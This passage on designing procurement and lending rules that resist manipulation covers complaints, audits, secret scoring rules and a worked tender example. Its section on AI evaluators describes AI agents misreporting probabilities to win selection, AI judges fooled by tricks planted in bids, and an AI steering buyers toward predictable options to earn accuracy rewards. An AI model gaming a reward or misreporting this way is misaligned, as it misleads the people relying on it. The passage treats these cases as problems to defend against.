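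A successful complaint may not help much either. In 2015, a firm objected to an exclusive certificate requirement in a county hospital's tender for medical equipment. The authorities agreed and ordered a new auction. The firm that had complained didn't take part. Exactly three others did, and the winner finished more than 13 points ahead. One case can't show how often this happens, but Chen's interviews suggest that complainants often stay away because they expect to lose again.

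Firms also have reason to fear retaliation, since both the buyer and the overseeing authority learn who complained. In Chen's model, firms are less likely to complain when the same district has more business to offer them later. If the authorities hid the complainant's name in half of all cases, the model predicts complaints in about 10% of auctions, up from about 1% now. Chen doesn't favour hiding every name, because that could encourage false reports. Where only four firms bid, the official might guess the name anyway.

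Outside campaigners have less to fear from reporting a buyer than bidders do, because they don't depend on that buyer for their next contract, though they usually know less about what a job requires. In Ukraine, Transparency International's local branch runs Dozorro, a website where anyone can report problems with tenders on the state's electronic procurement system. Counting the tenders that buyers corrected after a report would show that buyers respond, but not whether they later switched to methods that outsiders can't see.

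### What bidders and applicants submit

The most dependable way to protect inputs is to take facts from an independent record, as Colombia has begun to do. Manipulators can then turn to facts that no record covers, and honest people suffer when the record is wrong.

A bank can easily keep a record of every attempt at a score. Banning second attempts would hurt customers whose loan officer had made a typing error, so the bank could instead require a document for every change and keep the first rating next to the last. At the European bank, the improvement between the two ratings didn't help predict default. Lending on the first rating unless a document justified the change would have removed most of the reward for trying again, though experienced officers might have responded by entering favourable figures the first time.

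Penalties work best when they match the gain from lying. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a platform that selects the AI agents reporting the highest probabilities. It examines agents that fell just short of selection but could be selected if they misreported.

| What the agent's payoff depends on | Cases in which misreporting pays |
|---|---|
| Selection only | 100% |
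| Selection and a penalty for inaccuracy | 28% |
| An audited score that also offsets the gain from selection | 0% |

The inaccuracy penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small lie incurs only a tiny penalty, but near a cut-off it can gain the agent the full benefit of selection. The audited score removes this incentive to lie only if the platform knows how much selection is worth to the agent.

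Firm B is in the same position, since it needs only a little over two extra points. Suppose the contract would earn the firm €100,000, the town checks one certificate in ten, and a firm caught cheating loses the contract and pays a fine. Submitting a false certificate is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds €900,000, and a fine that large could bankrupt a small firm over an honest mistake. If the town checked half of the certificates, a fine of just over €100,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average.

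### Whether to keep the rule secret

Secrecy sometimes protects a score from manipulation. Chile's public bodies couldn't manipulate the score that helped select them for audits because they didn't know it existed, and Kenyans who couldn't see the formula often changed their behaviour in ways that didn't help them. But most people know they are being scored, and they have longer to learn the rule than the Kenyans, who had a week.

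*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score whose secret formula campaigners tried to reconstruct from data they collected from the public. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error a decision-maker makes by hiding a rule that already allows for manipulation. Hiding the rule can reduce error, but the paper shows that it can also add a lot of error, even when people's guesses about the rule are nearly right.

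The lender from the chapter on credit scoring shows why. It wants to approve people with honest scores of 60 or more, and it knows they will add up to 10 points to get a loan, so it sets the cut-off at 70. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone with an honest score of 60 or more reaches 70 and gets the loan. If it keeps the cut-off secret and everyone believes it is 69, people with honest scores between 60 and 69 stop at 69, and people already between 69 and 70 do nothing. Because of this one-point mistake, the lender refuses everyone with an honest score between 60 and 70, all of whom it wanted to approve. If people guessed 71 instead, only those with honest scores between 60 and 61 would lose out.

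Guesses also depend on whom people know. In experiments with real loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer past decisions to learn from.

If a town keeps the scoring weights for a tender secret, an official can sell hints about them. Bidder A can't tell whether bidder B received one, and A can't contest a scoring rule it has never seen. If the town publishes the weights, both bidders know whether to spend money on quality or cut their prices.

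#### Committing to a weaker rule

Economic theory suggests another reason to publish. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who sees a single manipulable number, such as a test score. A person's natural level is η, and γ is their ability to manipulate. If the decision puts a weight of β on the number, the person shows

x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy manipulation is in general. If η and γ are uncorrelated and the decision-maker corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the average squared error is

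(1 − β)² Var(η) + m²β⁴ Var(γ)

The first part is the cost of using the number too little. The second is the cost of manipulation, which rises steeply because a higher weight gives people more reason to manipulate and also lets more of the manipulation into the decision. With m and both variances equal to 1, the errors are:

| Rule | Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the number | 0 | 1.00 |
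| Assume nobody will manipulate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjust to people's behaviour until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The rule that assumes honesty is no better than ignoring the number. The best weight, 0.59, is lower than the one a decision-maker would reach by repeatedly fitting the rule to new data, but it is hard to stick to. People manipulate less at that weight, so the number becomes more informative, and the new data seem to justify a weight of 0.74. A lender that raises its weight in response will bring the manipulation back. Outsiders can check whether a lender has kept to a published weight, but not to a secret one.

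The result assumes that manipulation has no value in itself. Frankel and Kartik show that if a college also wants students who are good at preparing for tests, it may do better to put more weight on the score.

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to several features and finds that hiding the individual features from the lender can help. A separate body, such as a credit-scoring company, combines the features and gives the lender only the total. The best score puts too little weight on some features, to discourage manipulation, and too much on others, so that the total is still right on average. A lender who could see each feature would undo this by reweighting them. Applicants in this model still know the scoring rule. A town could similarly show the official who signs the contract only the totals, while letting each bidder see how it earned its own points.

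#### Adding chance to the score

Randomness can also make a score harder to target. Ball finds that it doesn't improve scores built as weighted sums when the decision can vary smoothly, like the size of a loan. It may help when the decision is yes or no, and Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg that favours random decisions in that case.

Suppose the lender replaces its cut-off with a lottery. The chance of a loan rises evenly from 0 at a score of 50 to 100% at 70, so each extra point adds 5 percentage points. The loan is still worth 50 to an applicant, so a point is worth 2.5, and most people in that range will add 2.5 points, whereas they would have added up to 10 to get past a cut-off. But someone with an honest score of 62 now gets the loan only 72.5% of the time, even after adding 2.5 points. Applicants who lose the lottery will find the result hard to accept, and a corrupt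 official could pass off a favour as chance.

### Audits after the decision

Choosing at random which decisions to audit keeps the rule itself predictable. In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller began selecting municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. The lotteries selected some municipalities more than once.

In *Do government audits reduce corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan used those repeats to see whether the effect lasted. They compared the corruption auditors found in municipalities that had been audited before with what they found in municipalities being audited for the first time. A lottery had chosen both groups, so they should otherwise have been similar. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Avis and his co-authors attribute most of the reduction to officials'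 fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

An 8% reduction is modest, but it was measured in a later audit, after officials had time to adapt. It could still overstate the total effect, because the audits covered only federal money and would have missed corruption that moved to local funds.

Chile's audits had a worse effect than Brazil's because a buyer could avoid most of the checks by switching procedures. Brazil's auditors followed federal money, so they could still check an official who spent it through another procedure. An audit is harder to escape when it covers something the official can't easily do without.

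Auditors can also miss manipulation when they look at one purchase at a time. In *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement*, Halvorson (2026) explains that each file can look compliant even when firms are taking turns to win, because the pattern appears only across many tenders. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general used records that public agencies already had and found signs of sham bids on a third or more of the highway contracts it reviewed. The cost was about $1.19 billion. Investigators can use such patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns don't prove collusion.

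Real outcomes are harder to fake than documents. A town can inspect the roof after two winters, and a bank can track which officers' loans default. But this evidence comes late and covers only the option that won, so if B builds the roof, the town never learns how A's would have held up.

### Defences for AI evaluators

A panel of AI judges is safer than a single judge if the same trick doesn't fool them all, but it adds little protection when each judge is easy to fool. Suppose a trick fools each judge 10% of the time, independently. It will fool a majority of three judges only about 3% of the time. If it fools each judge 40% of the time, it will fool a majority of three 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29% of the time. These figures are optimistic because real judges share some weaknesses.

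A town that asks an AI to predict how each bid would turn out sees only the result of the bid it picks. An AI that is rewarded for accuracy could therefore do well by steering the town towards the most predictable bid, which may not be the best. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that making several AIs compete, so that one gains only what another loses, removes this incentive. In a simple test environment, the method also eliminated manipulation that the AIs had already learned, but it hasn't yet been tested under the conditions of a real tender.

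Testing an evaluator helps protect it only if the tests resemble its real work. The exam-answer filter that did so well on familiar attacks missed nearly all attacks of the most effective kind. A town should test its evaluator on old bids for similar jobs, with tricks added to some of them, and keep those bids away from anyone who might train or tune a system on them.

In *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, Almeida (2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. AI is well suited to formal checks, such as whether a firm met the deadline or paid its taxes, but less so to judging merit, which involves choices about what public money should support. A person who signs whatever the AI recommends adds little protection, so a town could have someone score a random sample of bids without seeing the AI's scores, then compare the two sets of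 scores.

Human review can correct individual mistakes, but only when a bidder appeals. If bidders challenge an AI evaluator as rarely as they challenge officials in China, about 99% of its decisions will go unchallenged.

### Protecting one tender

Suppose the town applies these defences to its school roof decision, and an official still wants B to win. The last column of the table shows what might catch the official if the town left out only one defence.

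| Stage | Defence | If the town leaves it out | What might still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | An outside estimate of the roof's cost | The official splits the job and gives both halves to B | An audit that covers small purchases |
| Eligibility | Review by experts who don't know the bidders | The official adds a rule that excludes A | A complaint from A |
| Weights | The same weights for every school roof | The official sets the price weight at 40% | Experts who ask why this roof is different |
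| Bid documents | Certificates taken from the trade body's register | A false certificate wins B the contract | A random audit |
| Scoring | A tested evaluator, with human appeal | B plants a trick in its bid | A random check by a person |
| After signing | Outside approval of price increases | B bids low and raises its price later | Nothing at the earlier stages |

The last omission lets an official get around the other defences. At the announced weights, A wins by 87.5 points to 86 when it bids €1 million and B bids €700,000. The official privately promises B to approve extra work later, so B bids only €600,000. This cuts A's price score from 70 to 60 and its total to 84.5, and B wins with 86. Once the old roof is off, B reports rotten timber, and the official approves another €200,000.

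The town ends up paying B €800,000. If B had bid that amount, A would have won by 90.5 points to 86. Yet the criteria were fair, the certificates were genuine and the evaluator added up the scores correctly. A had no grounds for complaint when it lost, because bidding low isn't an offence. An auditor who examined only the award would find nothing wrong.

The town can work out in advance how large a price increase would have changed the winner. A and B tie when B's price is €650,000 and everything else stays the same. The town could write that figure into the contract and require an engineer from outside the department to inspect the site before B's total price goes any higher. It could also tell A about B's request, since A knows what such repairs should cost.

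Some of the timber may really be rotten, and an honest builder shouldn't have to wait a month for approval while rain falls into a classroom. But an official who wants to avoid the inspection will also claim that the repair is urgent, much as Chilean buyers justified direct purchases as emergencies. The town should therefore hire the engineer before work begins and agree on prices for likely repairs while A and B are still competing.
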